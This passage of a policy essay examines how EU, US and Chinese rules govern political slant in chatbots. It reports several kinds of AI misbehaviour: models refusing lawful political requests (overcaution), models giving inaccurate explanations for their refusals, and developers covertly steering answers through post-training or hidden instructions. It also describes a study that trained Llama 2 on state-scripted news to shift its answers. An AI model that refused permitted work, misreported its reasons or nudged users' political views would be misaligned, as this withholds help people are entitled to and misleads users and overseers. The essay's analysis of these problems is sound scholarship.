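| Publication (Article 42) | The company | The assessment, the measures and the audit report | Within three months of receiving the audit report |
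| Enforcement (Articles 65 to 74) | The Commission | Orders, binding commitments and fines | At any time |

The assessment covers four groups of risk. The first two are illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. The third includes "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and the fourth covers public health, children and gender-based violence. The harm can come from the service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it, even when the content is legal.

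The company then has to take measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Act lists examples, such as testing and adapting an algorithm or giving users more information, but the company chooses the measures and must consider how each one affects fundamental rights. If the auditor's verdict is anything less than positive, the company has a month to adopt a plan to follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It can remove confidential material from the public reports, but the Commission receives the complete versions.

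The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, or €1.2 billion if the company's turnover is €20 billion. It can also fine a company up to 1% of turnover for giving it misleading information.

### How a chatbot became a search engine

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU by the time of the designation, three and a half times the threshold. It was harder to decide whether a chatbot counts as a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format".

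In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, since a written summary with links is one possible format for search results. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of prompts. They also point to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's 2024 AI Act, under which a chatbot can be a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results into a single answer.

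The Act is hard to apply to chatbots mainly because it covers "intermediary" services, which transmit or store other people's information, whereas a chatbot writes its own text. Some scholars have concluded that a generative model therefore can't be a hosting service, the kind of intermediary that ChatGPT most resembles. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that OpenAI stores users' prompts and the custom chatbots they create. That is an indirect basis for applying the Act to ChatGPT, because the risk to civic discourse lies mostly in its answers. A simpler argument for covering AI-generated answers is that Google now puts AI summaries above the links in Google Search, which the Act undisputedly covers as a search engine.

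The European Commission took the broad view in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), which calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer. The EU courts may yet have to decide the point. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both challenged their own designations.

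The duties will apply to OpenAI from January 2027, because they start four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by then. If the first audit report arrives a year later, in January 2028, OpenAI can publish the assessment as late as April 2028, a year after France's presidential election.

### Answers written without a search

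It is unclear how far the duty extends to answers that ChatGPT writes from its training alone. Under another recital, when only some of a company's services fall within the Act, the rules apply only to those. OpenAI could argue that ordinary chat is a separate service. There is some precedent for this, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging.

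However, Article 34 covers a service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as a related system, and note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and compare the trained model to a search engine's index, so that even an answer drawn only from training counts as a kind of search. That comparison is strained because an index leads to pages a reader can open and check, and a trained model does not.

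The dispute may matter less for steering through post-training, because the same trained model normally writes answers both with and without web search. If a developer trains the model to favour one side, the slant can reach answers that use web search, and the company has to assess the risk for those answers whether or not the duty covers the rest. A recital in the AI Act supports this reading by placing AI models embedded in designated services under the Digital Services Act's risk rules. A system-prompt instruction or filter that operates only when the model does not search could still fall outside the duty.

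The larger gap is between stand-alone chatbots and those built into large platforms. A stand-alone chatbot with 40 million EU search users has no systemic-risk duty, however slanted its answers are. Grok falls under the duty where it forms part of X, which the Commission had already designated as a very large online platform. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if OpenAI had also built it into a social network.

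### A slant introduced through training

Suppose a company retrains the model behind its designated chatbot in March 2027, while Parliament is debating a bill to make AI developers pay for harm their products cause. Under the new rating instructions, answers that dwell on the bill's costs score higher. The system prompt stays the same, and every individual answer is accurate.

The risk assessment should cover this change because the rating instructions affect how the service functions, and a one-sided account of a bill before parliament is a foreseeable risk to civic discourse. The Commission would not have to show that the company meant to influence anyone, which is a large advantage over the FTC's deception theory.

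But the company itself first decides how serious the risk is. If the chatbot has as many EU users as ChatGPT and one in a thousand asks about the bill, about 159,000 people would read the slanted answers. If those answers shift opinion by about 10 percentage points, as Aldahoul and colleagues measured for a steered model, they would persuade about 16,000 of these people to take the company's side. The company could call that negligible in a union of 450 million people. It would have a much weaker case if the slant concerned a national election that millions of users asked about.

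The timing of assessments is also uncertain. The company must carry one out before it deploys "functionalities" likely to have a critical impact on the listed risks. It could say that a retrained model has the same functions as before and wait for the next yearly assessment, due in January 2028, when parliament may already have voted. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that AI services change much faster than traditional platforms and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them. The Commission could close this gap by stating that any retraining that measurably changes a model's political answers requires a new assessment.

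An auditor could probably determine whether the slant was deliberate, because the company must provide all relevant data, give access to its premises and answer questions. The auditor could compare the rating instructions from before and after March and test both versions of the model.

However, the Act does not require the auditor to test the model for political slant. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties, and might accept a well-organised assessment that covers deepfakes and foreign propaganda but never mentions the bill.

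Researchers have two routes to data. One lets researchers approved by the national regulator request internal data for a specific study of systemic risk. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to object, for example because the data would reveal trade secrets, and must propose an alternative if it does. It would probably object on such grounds to a request for rating instructions. The regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, then has 15 days to decide. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

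The other route, which doesn't require approval, gives researchers access to data that anyone can see on the service's interface. This is useful for studying social networks, where posts are public, but much less useful for chatbots, because each conversation is private.

The Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, inspect offices, order the company to explain its algorithms and require it to preserve records. If the slant threatened serious and urgent damage to users, the Commission could order temporary measures during its investigation. After the investigation, it could require the company to bring the service into compliance and fine it for an intentional or negligent breach. The company could also offer commitments, such as testing every new version for slant on laws that affect its business, and the Commission could make them binding.

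The Act does not specify whether the Commission could order the company to make its model give particular answers. An order to assess the retraining, withdraw it or test its replacement would fit the Act's wording. An order to present the bill more favourably would be much harder to reconcile with freedom of expression, which the Act requires both the company and the Commission to respect.

### How existing platforms have applied the duty

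Companies' published assessments suggest that an AI developer would look for steering by outsiders and largely overlook its own. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil-liberties and democracy groups Liberties and EPD, examines the reports that five companies published in November 2025 on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. The companies mostly blamed risks to civic discourse on "bad actors" such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts. They said much less about how their own ranking systems determine which political content people see.

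The groups rated each company on four criteria, using a scale from very weak to very strong. No company scored above "limited", the middle grade, on any of them. The companies scored worst on showing whether their measures worked, with Meta rated very weak and the other four weak. They listed many measures but gave no baseline figures to judge them against.

Google Search is the closest precedent for ChatGPT. In assessing Search's effects on civic discourse, Google concentrated on election disinformation and on directing users to credible sources, and wrote little about how a search engine shapes the information people receive the rest of the time. If OpenAI followed that example, it could write at length about people using ChatGPT to produce propaganda without discussing its own training choices. X did somewhat better than its competitors at discussing the risks that people see only one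 side or become afraid to speak, but it also concentrated on misuse.

Liberties and EPD campaign for stricter enforcement, and they chose the four tests. They could judge only the public versions of the reports, from which companies may have removed confidential results. Their main complaint is still easy to check, because anyone can see whether a public report contains figures on a measure's effects.

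The Commission and the national regulators have so far done little to correct companies. Their first joint overview of the reports compiled common risks and practices, and stated that it was neither guidance nor an assessment of whether anyone had complied. Liberties and EPD fear companies will conclude from this that better paperwork is enough.

The Commission has been tougher in individual cases. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Act over its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data, so the case did not establish what a company must do about civic discourse. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations in July 2026.

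The cases against TikTok are more relevant to steering, although they concern users' health. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features such as endless scrolling broke the Act because they encourage compulsive use. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026)). On 5 November the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendation algorithm draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image (Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026)). TikTok disputes this finding too.

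If the November finding stands, a company will have difficulty defending an assessment that examines outside manipulators but ignores its own algorithm. A developer would have similar difficulty if its assessment left out its rating instructions. But damage to civic discourse would be harder to establish than an eating disorder, which doctors can recognise without agreeing about politics. To show that an answer caused such damage, officials would first need some idea of what a fair answer would have been.

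The Commission is also investigating Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to undress people in photographs, and the results included at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The case partly concerns whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before introducing them, so the outcome could clarify when a change to a chatbot requires a new assessment. Political slant is a highly contested harm, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators can hope to achieve on more contested harms if they cannot enforce the Act in a case about child abuse.

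### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has been in effect since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

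A secretly slanted answer could meet the first two conditions, because a voter who believes a chatbot's summary is fair is less able to discount its lean and might vote differently as a result. The third condition, significant harm, is harder to meet. A chatbot that gave one party's supporters the wrong polling date would clearly harm them by making them miss the vote. It is much less clear that someone who turned against an AI liability bill after reading accurate but one-sided arguments has suffered significant harm. The ban therefore suits extreme cases better than the subtle steering a careful developer would choose.

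The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four listed risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter that contains this duty, and Meta refused to sign.

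The Code applies to the model itself, so it can cover chatbots that the Digital Services Act leaves out because they have fewer than 45 million EU users or don't search the web. But it mainly concerns how capable a model is of manipulating people. An assessment of that capability should detect the post-training that Hackenburg and colleagues used to make models more persuasive. It might not detect a model of ordinary persuasiveness that leans towards its developer's position on one bill. The developer also reports its findings to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public.

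### Vague terms, paid auditors and a political enforcer

Critics of the Digital Services Act complain that "civic discourse" could mean almost anything. This is a problem for political answers, because a company that trains its model to follow expert consensus can claim to be improving public debate while its opponents accuse it of harming that debate. But narrower wording would probably have missed chatbots, since legislators finished the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A duty written only for social media feeds would not cover ChatGPT. The European Commission can clarify the terms through guidelines, as it did for elections in *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). It could do the same for slanted answers on policy, which can influence opinion long before a campaign begins.

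Self-assessment has the same weakness as published specifications, since a company that is steering opinion can leave the steering out of its assessment. The Act's defenders can answer that the company knows its own systems best, and that it must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, so it would hold records that contradict a false assessment. This is a useful deterrent if a whistleblower or a suspicious test result gives the Commission a reason to look. Otherwise, the company may be free to destroy the records before the Commission examines them.

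The company also pays its auditor. The Act prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result, bars the auditor from selling the company related services for a year before and after the audit, and limits the relationship to ten consecutive years. These rules are sensible, but the auditor still depends on the company for its next contract. Legislators could have the Commission choose the auditors and recover the cost from the companies. The Act already charges designated companies a yearly fee, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income, to pay for supervision.

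A stricter system would cost more, and compliance is already expensive. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for a single large platform, and warns that such costs could discourage new competitors. The 45-million-user threshold limits this risk because developers don't pay these costs until they reach it. Enforcement is also slow. Investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, long enough for a developer to release several new models and retire the one under investigation.

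The most difficult objection is that the Commission both proposes EU laws and enforces this duty against the largest services. In the example of the liability bill, the Commission might be judging a chatbot that had criticised the Commission's own proposal. Even without an order to change the answer, a company facing a fine of 6% of turnover could decide that a more favourable summary was the cheapest way to mitigate the risk.

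Companies have some protection against this, because the Commission has to set out its preliminary findings and let the company respond before it decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can overturn the decision. But these protections work only once there is a formal decision to challenge, and a company that softens its model's answers in advance never gets one. Verfassungsblog, which supported ChatGPT's designation, treats outside pressure on the Commission as the greater concern. The United States has threatened trade measures over European technology rules and barred officials involved in them from entering the country, and the Commission could respond by delaying a case or reducing a fine. Independent oversight of the proceedings, which Verfassungsblog suggests the EU consider, would help with both problems, because the officials deciding whether an answer harmed public debate would not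 also be defending a bill or settling a trade dispute.

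## How these safeguards can give governments control over model answers

An official who can punish slanted answers can use that power to get answers that favour the government. The European Commission would be tempted to do this whenever it judged a chatbot's account of one of its own bills, and other governments have the same conflict of interest. Officials can name ideas they dislike in a standard, reward friendly developers with contracts, keep the law so vague that companies become cautious, make informal threats, or choose the auditors. China's government openly uses several of these methods, and researchers have measured how Chinese models answer.

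### China's content rules

China's rules for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

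Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the regulator also audits the models, paying particular attention to how they respond to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become more accurate at blocking political content.

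Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five non-Chinese models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

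Legal pressure probably accounts for much of the difference in refusals between Chinese and foreign models, though the study can't prove cause. Training text from an internet that China has censored for decades could also contribute, but if it were the whole cause, Chinese models should behave much like foreign ones when asked in English. They refused less in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against explanations such as weaker engineering. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect, though it is only one model. The two causes also overlap, because Chinese law requires developers to use lawful training data.

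A more recent experiment isolates the political pattern better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

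The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly removed posts that could bring people together more readily than posts that criticised officials. General caution about politics would not explain why the location matters so much.

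Russia may be a similar case. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused Russian-language questions about political figures at very high rates. Some of these refusals may have occurred only because the model did not recognise the person.

### Refusals in countries without such laws

Models made elsewhere also refuse to criticise restrictive governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. It requested protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14% of the requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They refused 34% of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia,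 Thailand and Turkey, where governments enforce laws against criticising the authorities. These figures count evasions, such as a flyer that praised its target, as refusals.

The Associated Press covered the study in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026). In its main example, Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

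The restrictive governments' laws did not apply to these requests. The researchers sent them from Australia to servers mainly in the United States, with the cloud providers' content filters switched off. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Such explanations are unreliable. Several models claimed to have a general policy against criticising world leaders but then criticised some.

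The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of the pattern. Law alone does not easily explain it, because Taiwan protects political speech but had a higher refusal rate than one of the five restrictive countries. Safety training may explain part of it. When models said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the other governments. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere.

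A government can also influence a model through its training text, without any power over the developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a widely used collection of web text for passages that matched Chinese state-coordinated news. Such passages appeared in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

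To test the effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect. Across 37 countries, commercial models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

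ABC News reports that the team found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. But governments now have a reason to try, and requiring developers to publish system prompts or rating instructions would not reveal such attempts.

In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the refusals the Oversight Board measured with the FTC's fear of secret ideological distortion, which he considers speculative. The comparison is useful but a little unfair to the FTC, because xAI did instruct Grok to ignore sources critical of its owner.

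### Naming an idea in the rule

China's reference to "core socialist values" is an extreme example of a standard that names favoured or disfavoured ideas. When a rule names an idea, developers learn which answers could get them into trouble, and officials what to look for. The US order on federal purchases names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and the first draft of the contract clause repeated that wording, as MeriTalk reported.

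Nobody has shown that this changed a commercial model's answers. The closest evidence is the timing of Anthropic's disclosures about even-handedness, but that timing also has an innocent explanation.

Legislators can avoid the problem by prohibiting conduct instead of ideas. For example, a ban on secret instructions to favour a political party would apply equally to left-wing and right-wing developers. The purchasing agency's later drafts show that officials can write such a contract without naming an ideology, although the final clause still lets them decide what counts as an ideology.

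### Power over contracts

A government can also reward or punish a developer through its purchases. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows the extent of this power, although the dispute was over military uses of Claude rather than slanted answers. After the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defence work.

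Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against the government and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington sided with the department by two votes to one in a case about a separate designation under a different rule. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

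The majority in Washington accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. A department that disliked a model's account of a war could try a similar argument, and if the court asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, the department would not have to prove that the model was slanted. The California ruling is some protection against this, but Anthropic had to wait about six months for it, and a smaller company that depended on government work might have given in by then.

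An agency could limit this power by publishing its political tests and the pass mark before it invites bids. A developer that failed could receive written reasons, time to correct the model, and the right to appeal to someone outside the agency. National-security purchases would be the hardest to bring under such rules, because departments can keep their reasons secret.

### Vague liability

The risk of an investigation can be enough to make a company change its model's answers. Suppose a developer thinks that a blunt answer about unconscious bias carries a 1% chance of an investigation that would cost $10 million in legal fees and staff time, for an expected cost of $100,000. A vaguer answer would lose the developer almost no customers, so it has a reason to give one even if it is confident of winning in court.

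The FTC's proposed deception policy could give the government control over model answers because companies would have to guess which objectives officials consider ideological. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) mentions a former FTC lawyer who sarcastically asked the agency to publish a quarterly "schedule of values". The article assumes that the FTC will punish answers its leaders dislike, which it has not done so far. But a company planning its next model also has to consider what a future commission might do.

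The best available evidence of overcaution comes from China. The Chinese models tested by Liu and colleagues refused 42% of requests to criticise a government, even though these requests involved no organising. When the researchers asked the models only to classify such requests, the three models that never refused this task correctly labelled them as involving no organising 95% of the time. So these models could distinguish criticism from organising but did not act on the distinction. The researchers suggest that developers may restrict too much because leaving forbidden content available is the more damaging mistake, but they could not rule out general safety training or the training text as causes.

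Limiting the policy to specific promises that a court can check would reduce the pressure, because a developer could comply without softening its models' answers. The agency could also issue binding advance opinions on whether a planned disclosure is adequate, though it would have to offer them to every company on the same terms.

### Letters and subpoenas

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it says or carries. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He objected to how chatbots answered when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Trump last, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*.

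Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies select or censor their models' inputs, and an explanation of whether they treat political viewpoints differently. He cited Missouri's consumer-protection law and said the companies might lose a federal liability protection.

An investigator looking for real steering would ask for some of the same records, but Bailey started from an answer he disliked and had no evidence of a hidden instruction. He correctly pointed out that Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, but how much that should count in a ranking is a matter of opinion. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted that Bailey wrote no letter to xAI, although Grok had praised Hitler that week.

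The letters appear to have led to no lawsuit or settlement, and it is unknown whether any of the four companies changed a model in response. Catherine Hanaway has since replaced Bailey.

The companies had a strong legal position. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general likewise cannot threaten a company with a consumer-protection case to change how its chatbot ranks the president. But a company has to be willing to challenge the threat, and Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School said that the formal rule doesn't matter if companies have more to gain from appeasing officials.

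Pressure of this kind comes from both parties. Bailey was a lead plaintiff in a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressuring social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and vaccines. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure had harmed them. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan, a Republican, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the same administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products.

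According to Platformer, conservative pressure led Meta to stop fact-checking political posts and YouTube to stop removing false claims about the 2020 election. The companies may have had other reasons, such as saving money. There is no equally clear example of a chatbot developer yielding to such pressure, but a developer could do so through post-training without leaving a public trace.

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish and explain their responses to government requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to deployment, and to tell users when a law or informal pressure has influenced an answer. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests to remove content. But a company that has decided to appease an official has little reason to report it, so legislators should also require officials to publish their requests.

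### Choosing the auditors

An official who chooses a model's auditor can influence the audit's result without changing the model. The auditor decides which questions to ask and what counts as a fault, and one who regards criticism of the government's border policy as bias will find many biased answers. China's regulator conducts its own audits, so developers know they need its approval. In the United States, the FTC's actions against NewsGuard have shown that an agency can also pressure an auditor it did not choose.

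One remedy considered for the EU's Digital Services Act would have the European Commission choose the auditors, so that they no longer depended on the companies. This would replace one conflict of interest with another, at least when an audit covered answers about the Commission's own policies.

Drawing auditors by lot would avoid both. Suppose ten firms qualify and three of them are reluctant to criticise the government. An official choosing two auditors could pick both from those three every time, while a lottery would do so only about 7% of the time (3/10 × 2/9). Someone would still have to decide which firms qualify, but outsiders can check published criteria such as experience and independence more easily than an official's reasons for choosing one firm.

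### Whether federal purchases change public chatbots

The American purchasing rules apply only to the models that agencies use, but developers may find it cheapest to sell the same model to everyone. A developer can write a separate prompt for a government customer in minutes, but a separately trained government model would need its own post-training and testing for every new version.

Spillover is therefore more likely when a prompt is not enough to satisfy the contract. In the experiments by Phan and colleagues on covert bias, retraining improved a model's balance much more than instructions did. If an agency set a standard that instructions alone could not meet, a developer might have to retrain the model, and would then have little reason to keep the older version for the public.

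Political restrictions in a model's weights can remain when another company hosts the model, as Chinese models show. The Oversight Board tested two DeepSeek models on Google's American cloud service, where any filter on DeepSeek's own website would not apply. Whenever the models answered a question about whether there were good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities, they said no. Liu and colleagues also distinguish restrictions in the weights, which are in every copy, from those in a company's own serving software, which are not.

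There is no good evidence on whether the American rules have changed the answers that public chatbots give. Nobody has published a comparison of a developer's federal and public models before and after a contract change, and agencies do not have to release their test results. Developers have a reason to please the government. Platformer noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. But this does not show that any of them changed its public chatbot to keep the business.

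An auditor with access to both versions could check for spillover with the same monthly comparisons that help detect steering. If both versions changed in the same direction after a new contract term took effect, while rival models stayed the same, spillover would be the likely explanation.

Contracts can also make it easier to keep the government's version of a model separate from the public one. An agency could state that its requirements apply only to the version it receives, and that officials may not consider the public chatbot's political answers when they award or renew a contract. These terms would not help if the developer trained a single model for both uses anyway, but they would remove its incentive to do so as a favour to the agency.

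### The case for public rules

The Electronic Frontier Foundation comes close to saying that the government should leave developers alone on accuracy. It argues that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*), but it still wants the FTC to protect consumers in other ways.

Without public rules, however, a few unelected owners would decide how far to steer public opinion. Voters can remove a government and courts can require it to give reasons, but neither can normally make a chatbot's owner explain why its answers about immigration changed. In July 2025, xAI moved Grok's answers to the right within days, and outsiders could follow part of what it did only because the company had chosen to publish its prompts.

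A government can influence every developer at once. In the earlier estimate, a steered model shifted public opinion by about half a percentage point if all the voters who consulted a chatbot received the same slanted answers. A developer with half of those users would have half the effect, and its users could compare its answers with a rival's. If a government persuaded every developer to favor it, the effect would be the full half point, and switching chatbots would not help. The officials responsible would also be the people voters are supposed to judge at the next election.

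Government steering therefore seems the greater danger wherever officials can influence all the main developers. But leaving owners to control model answers does not prevent government influence. An owner can favour a politician without being asked, as the instruction that protected both Musk and Trump from criticism showed. Owners who want government contracts or lighter regulation have a reason to do this. Public disclosure rules would help to expose such favours, provided officials had little say over which answers were acceptable.

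### How much to leave to officials

One way to compare safeguards is to list the political judgements an official must make before penalising a developer.

| Design | What officials decide | How a government could still misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality rule enforced by an agency | Which answers are slanted, and how badly | Punish answers it dislikes |
| Deception rule based on users' expectations | What users expect and which aims are ideological | Threaten companies whose models criticise it |
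| Factual disclosure by every large developer | Whether the published text matches the real one | Investigate only its critics |
| Several auditors drawn by lot | Which auditors qualify | Exclude hostile groups from the list |
| A court decision before any penalty | Which cases to bring | Make threats that never reach court |
| An expiry date | Whether to seek renewal | Offer a lenient renewal in return for friendlier answers |

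Requiring developers to disclose facts leaves officials the least room for politics. An inspector can check whether a published system prompt matches the live one without judging what the model should say about immigration. Officials could still enforce such a rule selectively, as Bailey's choice of recipients illustrates, so the law should make inspectors check every large developer on a fixed schedule. It should also make developers disclose changes made at a government's request. The American purchasing rules list what agencies can ask vendors to disclose, including changes made for other governments, but the list does not mention changes made for the federal government.

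Using several auditors helps where someone has to judge the answers. If a conservative, a progressive and a university group all had to find the same slant before an agency could act, an official would struggle to manufacture a violation. Some real steering would also go unpunished, because auditors often disagree. That is acceptable when the penalty is a fine or a lost contract, but each group should remain free to publish its own findings without the others' agreement.

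Courts can stop an agency from punishing a company for its views, but they are a weak check on pressure applied before any formal penalty, because a judge cannot review a phone call that the company never mentions. Legislators could also let users and independent auditors challenge government pressure, though these challengers would face the same difficulty of proving harm that defeated the lawsuit over social networks.

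Expiry dates limit how long a bad rule lasts, and anyone who wants to keep the rule has to defend it again. The White House budget office's memorandum on AI purchases has such a date, but the same office can extend it. The protection would be greater if Congress had to vote on renewal after the next election, when the officials who wrote the rule might no longer be the ones enforcing it.
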